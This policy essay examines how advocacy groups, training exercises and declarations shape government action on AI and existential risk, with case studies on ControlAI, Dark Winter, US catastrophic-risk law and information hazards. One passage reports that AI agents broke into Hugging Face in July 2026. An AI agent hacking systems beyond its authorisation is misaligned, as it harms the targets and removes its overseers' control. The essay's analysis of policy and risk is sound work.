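AI companies had much more contact with ministers than ControlAI, which was meeting backbenchers. lgonza and the co-author searched official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, held 314 of the 530, almost five a week. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind met the department 37 times, compared with 28 meetings for all organisations outside the industry combined.

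The count is a minimum, because ministers do not have to disclose informal contacts or their advisers' meetings. It also comes from people who want ControlAI to succeed, and it doesn't measure how much influence the companies gained. A minister may meet Google about a new data centre without discussing safety. The authors acknowledge that meeting interested parties is part of a minister's job and that meeting a minister differs from briefing a backbencher.

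The difference matters because ministers decide which bills the government introduces, control most of the Commons timetable and instruct the officials who negotiate abroad. A backbencher can ask questions, table an amendment, introduce a bill that will probably fail, and vote. ControlAI's 46 or so MPs are about 7% of the House. Even if all of them voted for NC12, a majority government could defeat it if its other MPs stayed loyal.

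ControlAI's method is also poorly suited to recruiting ministers. By convention, ministers defend agreed government policy in public, so even a minister convinced by a briefing would have trouble signing a statement that pressed the government to act. The number of signatures therefore does not measure how many ministers agree. A backbench campaign can reach ministers indirectly, by making the subject harder to avoid at question time and by persuading MPs who may later become ministers. ControlAI has also had some direct access, as its 160 meetings included a briefing for the prime minister's office.

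On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the compact, including human control and independent checks on developers, but no ban on superintelligence. It names the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI laboratories as having informed his view. He had spoken to the leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier.

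### Canada and the United States

A single ControlAI employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, or eleven a month. García Martínez averaged slightly fewer in Britain, about nine a month, so legislators outside Britain were also willing to accept such meetings. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* credits this work with leading to a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament, which put witnesses' answers on the public record. However, ControlAI has a clear interest in claiming the credit, and the figures for Canada count meetings rather than signatures.

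In the United States, slightly more than one full-time employee briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. Most of this contact was with aides, while nine in ten of García Martínez's introductory briefings were with parliamentarians. An aide can persuade a member or draft a clause, as the Washington aide in Nathan and Hyams's interviews did, but cannot take a public position for the member.

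Miotti, ControlAI's founder, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the organisation has also shared a draft bill with the offices of American legislators from both parties. It would ban superintelligence while letting other AI development continue. The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would also pause other advanced AI. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report, describes ControlAI as an adviser on that bill.

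Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Sanders and Casar bills were in committee after the midterm elections of November 2026. The proposed pause would apply to systems that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The Democrats had just won both chambers, which improved the bills' chances of a hearing. Trump could still veto them, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

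## Did the course or declaration cause the policy?

ControlAI wrote the British bill to ban superintelligence with a parliamentary lawyer, so nobody has to guess where its clauses came from. Most claims that a course or a declaration led to a policy are much harder to check. Attribution means showing that the policy would not have come about, or would have come later or weaker, without the course or declaration. Nobody can rerun events with the course left out, so an evaluator has to combine several kinds of indirect evidence:

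- Order of events: officials must have started on the policy after the course or declaration. The start of the work matters more than the announcement. Britain, for instance, was already setting up its AI safety institute when governments met at Bletchley.
- Traces in the text: the policy may contain a phrase, a definition or even a mistake that came from the organisers. An unusual phrase is better evidence than a common one.
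- Testimony from people with no stake: organisers need credit to raise money, and politicians like to present ideas as their own. A retired official, or minutes that someone took before the outcome was known, will be more reliable.
- Rival causes: a war, an accident or an election may explain the policy equally well.
- Comparison: similar governments without such a course or declaration should have acted differently. This works better for courses, which reach only some officials, than for public statements, which every government can read on the same day.

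Evidence that the policy came first can refute a claim that the course or declaration caused it, but a later policy is only weak support for the claim, because many other things also happened before it. If the policy repeats a distinctive phrase from the course or declaration, this shows that the organisers supplied the wording, but officials may already have wanted the policy.

### The smallpox exercise

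To support its 2017 recommendation of pandemic exercises, the Global Priorities Project wrote that the US government invested heavily in smallpox countermeasures in 2002, and bought enough vaccine for every citizen, partly because an exercise had shown how poorly prepared the country was. The proposal cites a 2006 World Health Organization paper for this and does not name the exercise, but Dark Winter fits the description best.

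Four organisations owned the Dark Winter exercise, which took place at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, according to its final script, the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001). Former senior officials played members of the National Security Council at three meetings covering 14 days of a fictional outbreak, while people from the media watched, according to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*. In the scenario, attackers had released smallpox in three shopping malls. CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002) reports that on day 13 there were 16,000 reported cases and 1,000 deaths, and vaccine was running out.

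The main dates for the vaccine come from *Acambis/Baxter will produce 155 million doses by end of 2002* (2001), a press release from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Acambis was a British vaccine maker.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2000 | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) order 40 million doses for delivery by 2004 |
| 22–23 June 2001 | Dark Winter |
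| 11 September 2001 | Hijackers attack New York and Washington |
| September 2001 | The CDC raise the order to 54 million doses and bring delivery forward to late 2002 |
| 18 September 2001 | Postmark on the first anthrax letters, which with later ones killed five people |
| October 2001 | HHS announces a plan to buy a dose for every American |
| 28 November 2001 | HHS announces a contract for 155 million more doses, for a planned total of 286 million |

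The government therefore signed the main contract in 2001, and delivery followed in 2002. More importantly, the government had begun to rebuild its stock before Dark Winter. CIDRAP News' *Acambis wins new contract to supply 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine* puts the September 2000 order at $343 million. The government also had 15.4 million old doses in storage, which it hoped to stretch to 77 million by diluting them. About 55 million doses were already in storage or on order when the exercise began, so they were not a result of it.

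The attacks explain the timing of the larger purchase much better than the exercise does. Eleven weeks passed between Dark Winter and the hijackings. The only new order HHS lists that may date from that period is the enlarged CDC contract, but HHS dates it only to September, so it may have followed the attacks. In the eleven weeks after the hijackings, HHS planned and signed the contract for 155 million doses. In its press release, HHS attributed the purchase to growing concern about biological terrorism and did not mention Dark Winter. CNN (2001) linked the contract to the hijackings and the anthrax deaths, and HealthDay's *U.S. Boosts Production of Smallpox Vaccine* (2001) reported that these had made the purchase more urgent. Britain, whose officials had not taken part in Dark Winter, ordered smallpox vaccine in April 2002.

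But the attacks do not fully explain why the government chose smallpox. The letters contained anthrax, which does not spread from person to person, and smallpox vaccine does not protect against it. Somebody had to argue that smallpox might be next, and Dark Winter had given people a vivid reason to think so. Congress had also heard about the exercise before the hijackings. Cole (2001), in *Terrorism*, reported on 14 August that the former senator Sam Nunn had told a House hearing about it. In the exercise, a national stockpile of 12 million vaccine doses lasted 12 days.

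Even so, smallpox preparedness already had an influential advocate in D. A. Henderson, who had led the disease's worldwide eradication and published a warning about bioterrorism in *Science* in 1999. He had founded the Johns Hopkins centre that helped to run Dark Winter, and by November 2001 he was director of public health preparedness at HHS. He would probably have argued for the vaccine with or without the exercise. To some extent, then, Dark Winter and the purchase both came from a small group of experts who had worried about smallpox for years.

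How much credit does that leave for the exercise? One way to divide credit between two causes, borrowed from game theory, is to average what each adds with and without the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of the government buying vaccine for everyone was:

- 2% with neither the exercise nor the attacks
- 6% with the exercise alone
- 70% with the attacks alone
- 80% with both

The exercise then adds 4 percentage points without the attacks and 10 with them, an average of 7. The attacks add 68 points without the exercise and 74 with it, an average of 71. These averages sum to the full rise of 78 points, so the exercise's share is 7/78, or about 9%.

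The answer depends mostly on the figure for the attacks alone. Someone who thought officials frightened by anthrax would probably have bought antibiotics and left smallpox aside might lower that figure from 70% to 40%, which would raise the exercise's share to 28%. But the order of September 2000 and Henderson's position both suggest that officials would have thought of smallpox anyway, so a share of a tenth is easier to defend than a quarter. Even a tenth would be a large effect for two days' work, since the main contract alone was worth $428 million. "Partly" fairly describes the exercise's role, but the 2017 proposal omits the attacks, which were probably the main reason officials acted.

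### The American law on catastrophic risk

The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) is probably the clearest case of a government adopting the field's own vocabulary. The bill is dated 23 June 2022 and became law that December as part of a much larger defence act. The resulting law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6*, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" and gives examples including nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes and threats from emerging technologies.

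In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Sundaram and Mani (2025) credit Bostrom with coining the term "existential risk" and find it unclear how Congress selected its examples. The examples closely match the dangers that researchers in the field usually list, but Congress left out the contested half of Bostrom's definition, which concerns humanity's potential. The wording is good evidence that ideas from the field reached the people who drafted the law. It does not show who brought them, because dozens of organisations used these terms by 2022.

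Lobbying records are more specific. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk* shows that the group lobbied on the Senate bill and its House counterpart, which the Republican Michael McCaul sponsored. One of the group's lobbyists had been a director at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), responsible for individual and community preparedness, and had been seconded to the Senate committee that handled the bill. A bill gets its number only when it is introduced, so these records show that the group supported the bill but not that it had the idea. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, also publicly backed the senators' plan in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*.

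In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's press release *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, the Republican sponsor, Rob Portman, instead gave Covid-19 as the reason for the bill, saying it had shown that the country was not ready for some deadly risks. He and the Democratic sponsor, Gary Peters, had little reason to thank lobbyists in a press release, so not mentioning outside help is not evidence that they had none. But every legislature had been through the pandemic, and few if any others responded by defining existential risk in law, which suggests that American advocates made some difference. Britain had both the pandemic and many of the field's researchers, but passed nothing similar. The American law may have needed the pandemic, the advocates and two willing senators on the relevant committee.

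None of this evidence suggests that a training course or a signed declaration led to the Act. The Act supports the view that people who know Congress can get a text on catastrophic risk into law when a recent disaster has made it easier.

The change inside government has been modest. The Senate committee had described a new interagency committee that would assess the risks and judge whether plans for keeping the government running were adequate. The final law instead required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment with other agencies. The U.S. Code gives the Secretary no new authority beyond coordinating and facilitating that work. Their report to Congress had to include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years and a forecast of whether it would rise or fall significantly in the next ten.

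The department gave the assessment to a research centre that the think tank RAND runs for it. The report was due by 23 December 2023. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced it on 31 October 2024 and described it as covering six threats. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) carries the usual notice that its results do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy. Officials therefore have an expert account of the danger that they had lacked, but they have not committed to its findings. The next assessment is due by the end of 2033.

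The Act's more practical duties depend on a strategy that has no deadline. The Secretary must add a strategy to federal emergency plans for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, assuming that infrastructure has failed, state governments barely function and the armed forces are busy elsewhere. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year, and Congress must receive a report within a year of the exercise, but neither deadline starts until the strategy is written.

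FEMA's future has also been in doubt. President Trump called for an end to the agency in its current form on the fourth day of his second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). A council that reviewed the agency published its final report on 7 May 2026. Under the council's plan, as summarised in KPMG's *Navigating the FEMA Review Council Final Report* (2026), states and local governments would lead on preparedness while FEMA concentrated on standards, coordination and support in catastrophes. The Act's duties would fit that narrower role, if the agency still has the staff to carry them out.

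### Two UN texts and the Simon Institute

UN Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda* in September 2021. He wrote that continued technological advances, climate change and new animal-borne diseases had made extreme or even existential risks more likely, and that "an effort is warranted" to define and identify them better. The 2017 proposal had found that the UN paid little attention to such risks as a whole.

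The Simon Institute opened in Geneva only in 2021, so it is unlikely, though not impossible, that it played a large role in this passage. There seems to be no published evidence that it played any. The wording could also have come from older research centres or from officials who had just lived through Covid-19.

The Simon Institute clearly contributed to a later UN text, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing note published by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). Two of its seven authors, including the first, worked for the institute, which also paid for the literature review and survey behind it. The researchers started from a list of 302 hazards compiled by UNDRR and the International Science Council, and used 254 responses from specialists to identify ten that could grow into a global catastrophe, such as deadly pandemics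 and nuclear winter. They also named climate change and AI as processes that could make other hazards worse. The original list did not appear to cover hazards from AI.

When the institute reported in 2022 that two international bodies wanted to understand global catastrophic risks better, a critic called their interest extremely non-committal. The bodies were probably UNDRR and the Science Council. If so, their interest led them to commission the literature review. Sundaram and Mani, who also co-wrote the briefing note, confirm that both bodies commissioned it.

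The institute can therefore take much of the credit for the document, but the document is not itself a policy. Because an outside organisation paid for the research, nobody can tell whether UNDRR would have spent its own money on the subject. Stauffer and colleagues also present their work as a response to the need that Guterres had identified, so an official text helped the institute do its work, and the institute may not have influenced that text. A later change in what UNDRR does would be better evidence. For example, if UNDRR used the briefing note's reasoning to add AI to its list of hazards, an evaluator could trace that decision back to the institute.

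### What remained in Finland

Finland should be the easiest place to find lasting effects, because its foreign ministry paid for the 2017 proposal and hosted one of the workshops in Helsinki. The proposal's acknowledgements include thanks to several Finns and state that the ministry's support and advice improved the result "immeasurably".

Ten years later, the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs set up a group of experts on AI. According to the ministry's *Foreign Minister Valtonen to appoint expert group*, its task was to examine what AI means for Finland's foreign and security policy, focusing on the security of Finland and Europe and on strategic competitiveness. Patrik Gayer of the Finnish company NestAI chairs the group, whose members include Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and several professors and technology entrepreneurs. The group was to report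 to the minister by the end of November 2026.

The policy came after the earlier project, but little else suggests continuity between them. The announcement mentions neither existential risk nor the project. None of the group's eight named members appears in the acknowledgements of the 2017 proposal. The surname Kaski appears in both, but refers to two different people. The minister's reasons were that AI is changing the balance of power between states and that this had received less attention than AI's economic effects. Any European foreign ministry could have given those reasons in 2026 without knowing about the Oxford workshops.

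Finland's long-standing interest in the future may explain both projects. Its parliament has had a committee responsible for the future since the 1990s, which the 2017 proposal mentions. A country with such a committee is more likely than most to pay for research on human extinction and to ask experts about AI. The two projects are therefore better described as a coincidence than as one continuing the other, unless evidence of a link turns up inside the ministry. A researcher could look for that evidence by asking the officials who attended in 2016 what they did with the ideas and whether any of them advised on the new group.

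This would also be a fair test of the hope that one senior person might be persuaded. That person might have kept raising the subject in the ministry for a decade without appearing in any press release. Finland's support for the November 2026 call from Paris for independent evaluations of AI is another decision worth asking about.

### The break-in of July 2026

In the second half of 2026, it became much harder to tell whether a course or declaration had caused a policy. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the employees' letter, the essay by Anthropic's chief executive, more ControlAI briefings and a series of government measures followed in the next months. AI was also improving quickly enough for officials to notice it in their own work. Any of these might explain why a minister started to pay attention.

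The break-in probably helped to produce some of the letters, so the two cannot be treated as separate causes. The employees published their letter within weeks of the break-in. If an incident leads to both a letter and a new policy, the policy will come after the letter even if no official read the letter.

What each measure contains, and when work on it began, can still help to separate the causes.

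| Measure | Sign of the campaigns | Sign of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| British amendment on emergency shutdown, March | ControlAI helped to draft it | None: it came four months earlier |
| British bill to ban superintelligence, September | ControlAI wrote it with a lawyer | Perhaps in how many legislators supported it |
| US–China channel, September | None visible | It covers AI "incidents" |
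| White House accord with companies, September | Heads of some of the companies had signed the 2023 statement | It requires controls against unintended hacking |

The two American agreements address systems that break into computers, so they seem to be responses to those systems. Two weeks before signing the accord, Trump called the extinction warning a hoax, so the warning is unlikely to have persuaded him to sign. The British measures have a documented author, ControlAI, which had been at work since 2024. The break-in may have made legislators more willing to support a ban, but ControlAI had the bill's main idea long before it.

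A comparison between countries also suggests that the break-in and the pace of progress created general concern, and that the campaign turned some of it into a specific demand. News of the break-in reached every capital, while ControlAI has concentrated on Britain, Canada and the United States. Legislators have introduced bills to ban superintelligence in Britain and the United States, and ControlAI reportedly advised on the American one too. By contrast, the 21 countries behind the Dutch call of September asked for mandatory testing and possibly an oversight body. However, ControlAI may have chosen countries where legislators were already more receptive.

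Testimony is less helpful here. When Downing Street listed who had informed the British prime minister's plans in November, it left out ControlAI, although the campaign had briefed his office. A prime minister has good reason to cite his own experts and famous executives ahead of a campaign group that wants him to go further, so the omission is weak evidence that the campaign had no influence.

### How long to wait before judging

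An evaluator who looks too early may dismiss an effort that later succeeds. The Global Priorities Project chose two examples of slow progress that suggest very different waiting times. Climate policy took about six decades to reach the Paris Agreement, and the ban on blinding lasers took twelve years.

Nine years have passed since the 2017 proposal. By October 1995, nine years after the first call to restrict blinding lasers, states had adopted the text of the protocol. Climate policy was at the same point in the 1960s, more than twenty years before the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was created. The effort to get governments to take existential risk seriously as a whole is therefore behind schedule compared with the laser ban, but has barely started compared with climate policy. Existential risk is much closer to climate change in breadth and cost, since few armies depended on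 blinding lasers and states gave up little by banning them.

Both examples also ended in an agreement, which makes them a biased sample. Patience will always seem to have worked if only successful campaigns are considered. Talks on autonomous weapons, held under the same UN convention as the laser protocol, are a useful contrast. They began in 2014 and continue without having produced a treaty, whereas the laser ban was in force after twelve years. Nobody can say yet whether the newer talks are slow or have failed.

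Even an agreement does not guarantee that states will join it or comply with it. According to the 2017 proposal, only 107 states had joined the laser protocol thirty years after the first call for it, and states may not keep their promise under the Paris Agreement to limit warming.

Waiting longer for a policy to appear also makes it harder to tell whether a course caused it, because other possible causes accumulate and people forget who persuaded whom. A diplomat who attended a workshop in 2016 has since lived through a pandemic, a war in Europe and the arrival of AI that can do much of an office job. She may not know whether the workshop or these later events led her to take catastrophic risk seriously.

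Organisers can reduce this problem by keeping records from the start. They could write down which clause, budget line or office they expect to influence and by when, and leave the prediction with someone independent. They could also ask participants before the course what they already plan to do. If the organisers of Dark Winter had asked the CDC in June 2001 how much smallpox vaccine it intended to buy, and asked again in August, there would now be a direct measure of how much the exercise changed those plans before the September 11 attacks.

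## When government attention increases the danger

An evaluator who shows that a course or declaration changed policy still has to find out whether the change made anyone safer. In 2017 the Global Priorities Project warned that efforts to raise awareness of existential risk are very difficult to "take back", and that their framing can matter a great deal. For example, a defence ministry that learns from a course that a new technology might be powerful enough to end civilisation will still know this after the organiser cancels the course.

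The 2017 proposal describes a fairly mild failure, in which a government creates a weak office for existential risk and other departments conclude that the danger is no longer their concern. A worse failure occurs when officials remember how powerful a technology is but forget why they should avoid it. Suppose a diplomat returns from a course and reports that an engineered virus could kill millions and that present defences would not stop it. A health ministry might respond by improving its disease surveillance, but a defence ministry reading the same report might suspect a rival of working on such viruses and begin secret research of its own.

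One argument for waiting is that nobody can withdraw a warning, whereas someone who keeps quiet this year can still speak next year. But governments may take decades to act on a large problem, so waiting also has a downside.

### The letter to Roosevelt

The usual example of a warning that started a race is the letter Einstein signed in 1939, a few months after chemists in Berlin announced that they had split the uranium atom. According to the Library of Congress' *Einstein’s Fateful Letter* (2020), the physicist Leo Szilard and two colleagues first approached Einstein because they wanted to keep Germany from getting uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. Einstein knew the Queen of Belgium, but the plan grew into a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project* quotes the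 letter's warning that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. Einstein and Szilard feared that Germany was already working on such a bomb and urged the United States to begin its own research. German History in Documents and Images' *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* explains that the outbreak of war delayed the letter until mid-October. Roosevelt then set up a Uranium Committee.

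The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) claims that the letter led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Historian Alex Wellerstein's *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014) gives the letter much less credit. Roosevelt had heard about fission before it arrived, and something like the Uranium Committee might have started anyway. By early 1941 the committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to be ready soon, and it had not convinced the scientists who ran government research that a bomb was worth trying to build.

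The decisive push came from Britain, where a similar group, the MAUD Committee, had concluded that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought. The British sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to make sure the Americans understood. In late 1941 he won over Vannevar Bush, a senior science administrator, who took the work away from the Uranium Committee and sped it up. The full Manhattan Project was under way by late 1942.

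Wellerstein thinks that after the war the American government deliberately exaggerated Einstein's role. It slipped his letter into many early copies of its official account of the project, suggesting that even a famous pacifist had thought the bomb necessary.

Einstein's letter therefore contributed little to the Manhattan Project, but the episode still gives some support to the fear of races. The British finding was also a message from scientists to officials about a dangerous technology. It had more effect than the letter because it told the Americans that they could build the bomb, and sooner than they had expected. Like the tax letters for the Brazilian mayors, it gave officials a practical step within their power, in this case building a weapon.

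The Americans were also competing with a rival that was barely trying to build a bomb. Several countries researched atomic bombs during the war, but only the United States went on to set up a programme to produce them. Einstein later regretted signing the letter, according to The Jewish Chronicle, although he pointed to the danger that Germany would make the bomb.

His letter was at least private. An open letter or declaration reaches both rivals at once, and the common knowledge that protects an official from ridicule at home can make governments more suspicious of each other. Suppose neither of two governments wants a weapon for its own sake, but each would start a weapons programme if it thought there was at least a 30% chance that the other had one. At first both put the chance at 10%, so neither starts. Then famous scientists publish a warning that the weapon is possible. Each government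 knows that the other has read it and raises its estimate to 40%, so both start programmes.

Racing can harm even the leading country. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, points out that military discoveries leak, perhaps faster when the leader is further ahead. A country that already has far better conventional weapons than its enemies may therefore end up worse off by rushing to invent a fission bomb, because its enemies would then get one sooner. Trainers could teach this argument to defence officials.

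Fear of losing a race is already a common reason for rejecting controls on AI. The Speaker of the House opposed a slowdown for this reason in September 2026. There seems to be no published evidence that warnings of extinction created that fear, and governments also had commercial and military reasons to want the technology.

### Telling attackers where to look

A warning can also reach people who want to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom classifies the ways true information can do harm. The harmful information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb. He calls it an "attention hazard" when simply drawing attention to an especially potent idea increases the risk, even if the idea is already public. Attackers have many ways to do harm and do not know which would work best, so an expert who tells the public what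 to fear most helps them narrow their search.

Suppose a group can try three of 100 possible methods, and five of the 100 would work. If it chooses at random, it has about a 14% chance of picking at least one that works. If experts publicly name ten methods that worry them, including the five that work, and the group chooses at random from those ten, the chance rises to 92%, even though the experts have not explained how to carry out any of them. The example exaggerates the danger, because carrying out a method is often harder than choosing it.

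The best-known evidence of an attention hazard comes from al-Qaeda. In 2001 a *Wall Street Journal* reporter in Afghanistan bought two computers stolen from the group's office in Kabul (ArtsJournal, 2004). Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of one. In a message from April 1999, he reportedly told a colleague that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to produce. The two men started a small programme the following month.

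This is unusually direct evidence, because al-Zawahiri was writing to a colleague and had no public to impress. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2026) describes the plans and laboratories that American forces later found in Afghanistan, which showed that the group's interest was real. But terrorists could get the idea in other ways. Mowatt-Larssen, a senior fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, compiled a timeline of terrorists' efforts to acquire weapons of mass destruction. It covers several other groups, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. An attack like that draws far more attention to such weapons than a seminar does. Al-Qaeda also never carried out a biological attack, so in this case the warnings may have done little lasting harm.

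Clumsy attempts to keep an idea secret often backfire, because an attacker may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a memoir he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. He accepts that work on existential risk might do more harm than good, though he would like to believe that it reduces the danger on balance.

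An exercise can also create an attention hazard. Until the government's new smallpox vaccine arrived, any would-be attacker could learn from the publicity around Dark Winter that the country was short of doses.

### When security agencies take over

Scholars of international relations use "securitisation" to mean persuading people that something they value faces a threat to its existence, and so winning their acceptance of measures that normal politics would not allow. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, proposed treating the survival of humankind this way instead of using the language of national security, which he thought could make existential threats worse.

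Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, value the attempt but see dangers in it, starting with the word "humanity". Powerful people have often denied that others were fully human, for instance by calling them savages, and a state that claims to speak for humanity may be serving its own interests.

Hobson and Corry also object to treating a risk as if it were a threat. A threat is direct and close, like an army at the border, and it ends when the army leaves. A risk concerns conditions that might make harm possible later. Emergency measures aimed at those conditions can cover almost anything and may never end. Governments developed their security institutions to protect nation states, and they doubt that anyone can apply the same methods to the whole planet without dividing people into "us" and "them". They fear that the work would fall to "a global security elite" that reinforced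 existing inequalities between states.

This argument is largely conceptual, but Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp offer historical examples in *Democratising Risk*, which appears in Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024). Within 45 days of the September 2001 attacks, the United States passed a law that allowed it to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. In response to nuclear weapons, the country gave the president sole power to launch an attack and built up unprecedented secrecy, which may have done little to stop the weapons from spreading. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after the researchers accounted for the severity of the disaster. That is only a correlation, and countries that grant more of these powers may differ in other ways.

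ControlAI's British proposals for emergency shutdowns and for monitoring "precursors" to superintelligence raise some of the same concerns. Hobson and Corry expect emergency measures to spread to the conditions for later harm, and precursors are such conditions. But Parliament would have to grant these powers openly, so the proposals remain part of normal politics. The danger would be greater if officials could later decide in secret what counts as a precursor.

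Emergency language may also be accurate. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that the threat of nuclear war already puts humanity in an emergency, which the liberal international order has failed to address. On that view, protecting normal politics also carries risks, because normal politics has left the danger in place.

Cremer and Kemp want to prevent abuses by letting many more people decide which risks to take. They think everyone has a claim to be heard because human survival concerns everyone. They also argue that varied groups reason better than uniform ones, citing work by Hong and Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers was more accurate than a less diverse group whose members were individually better. They see voters as a safeguard too, since ordinary citizens would be very unlikely to agree to sacrifice a billion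 living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a vast future. They want citizens' assemblies to consider policies to reduce existential risk before governments adopt them.

Hong and Page's work supports assemblies less than it seems to, because their problem-solvers all agree on what counts as a better answer, while people discussing humanity's future often don't. Voters are not a reliable safeguard either, since after an attack they may want emergency powers as much as ministers do. Stronger reasons for assemblies are fairness and public scrutiny, which makes it harder for an agency to abuse its powers.

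### How far the replies go

People who favour speaking out can reply that governments would have noticed the technology anyway. The history of the bomb supports this reply, which partly answers the worry about races. Wellerstein quotes the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who wrote after the war that American scientists would have found fission within weeks even if the Germans had kept it secret. But even a two-year delay would give governments more time to agree on limits before a race starts.

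The reply also threatens the case for courses and declarations, because neither achieves much if governments notice everything by themselves. To avoid this problem, the reply has to be narrowed to the claim that governments notice a technology's power without help but overlook its danger to everyone. This is plausible, since armed forces routinely look for new weapons, but usually no one is responsible for preventing human extinction. Even so, the reply does little to address attention hazards, because terrorist groups have fewer experts than governments. Al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had not noticed biological weapons until others talked about them.

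Another reply is that when campaigners stay silent, industry has more influence over government. This argument is strongest for AI, where British ministers already met companies far more often than they met ControlAI. If campaigners had stayed away, ministers would still have heard about AI, mostly from people who sell it. The same reasoning partly answers the worry about securitisation, because security agencies will form a view of AI whether or not anyone else speaks. But it does not justify publishing details about pathogens, since withholding them gives no company more influence.

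Openness answers Hobson and Corry most directly, because it lets the public correct the framing. If the scientists had not issued their warning in public, critics could not have objected that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. But openness makes attention hazards worse, because an assembly that hears in public about society's weakest points also informs attackers. In a race between two governments, publicity may alarm a rival or push both sides towards talks such as the new US–China dialogue.

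Organisers therefore need different rules for different risks. An attacker learns little from a public argument about how to govern AI, and secrecy would mainly help companies and security agencies. Discretion matters much more for engineered pandemics, where a small group might act on what it hears.

### What trainers and drafters can do

The Global Priorities Project advised anyone planning a large effort to consult a wide range of interested parties first, and to avoid alienating the researchers and technology companies whose help governments will need. Consulting only fellow campaigners, or the donors who already influence some courses, would not be broad enough. If a text might start a race, its drafters should also show it to someone who knows how the rival government is likely to read it.

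*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) recommends trying to anticipate hazards before scientists do the work. Trainers could likewise have a biosecurity specialist check a course outline before anyone makes the slides, because several people will have copies once the slides exist.

Officials rarely need the details that an attacker would want. A health minister needs to know how fast hospitals would fill and how long a vaccine would take, but not how someone made the virus. The organisers of an exercise can therefore describe the effects of an invented pathogen without explaining how to make it. The results are harder to handle because joint planning may require states to reveal the limits of their defences. For this reason, the Global Priorities Project thought that thorough exercises might be possible only among countries that trust each other deeply.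 Organisers could give participants the full list of gaps that an exercise finds and publish each one only after someone has fixed it.

They should also leave such things out quietly, since a speaker who announces that a slide is too dangerous to show will make people curious. Al-Zawahiri's message is a good reason not to impress an audience by telling them how easy a weapon would be to make. Comparisons need similar care. The scientists' 2023 statement ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The nuclear comparison is the riskier of the two, because several governments want nuclear weapons and a defence ministry could take it as a reason to get ahead in AI.

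Einstein signed two famous warnings. In 1939 he asked the US government to start research that might lead to a bomb. In 1955 he and his fellow signatories asked all governments to settle disputes peacefully and invited scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet, which they did. The second example suggests pairing a warning with a cooperative action wherever possible. This can't be a strict requirement, because nobody could have offered Nazi Germany a credible joint project in 1939. Terrorists will not cooperate either, so a warning about engineered viruses should come with a protective measure, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Where the worry is securitisation, drafters can ask for a civilian body to lead the work and for any emergency power to expire unless the legislature renews it.

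Drafters can test a proposed action by asking how a rival would respond to it. The rival could accept an offer of mutual laboratory inspections, but a promise to build up national capability gives it a reason to build up its own.
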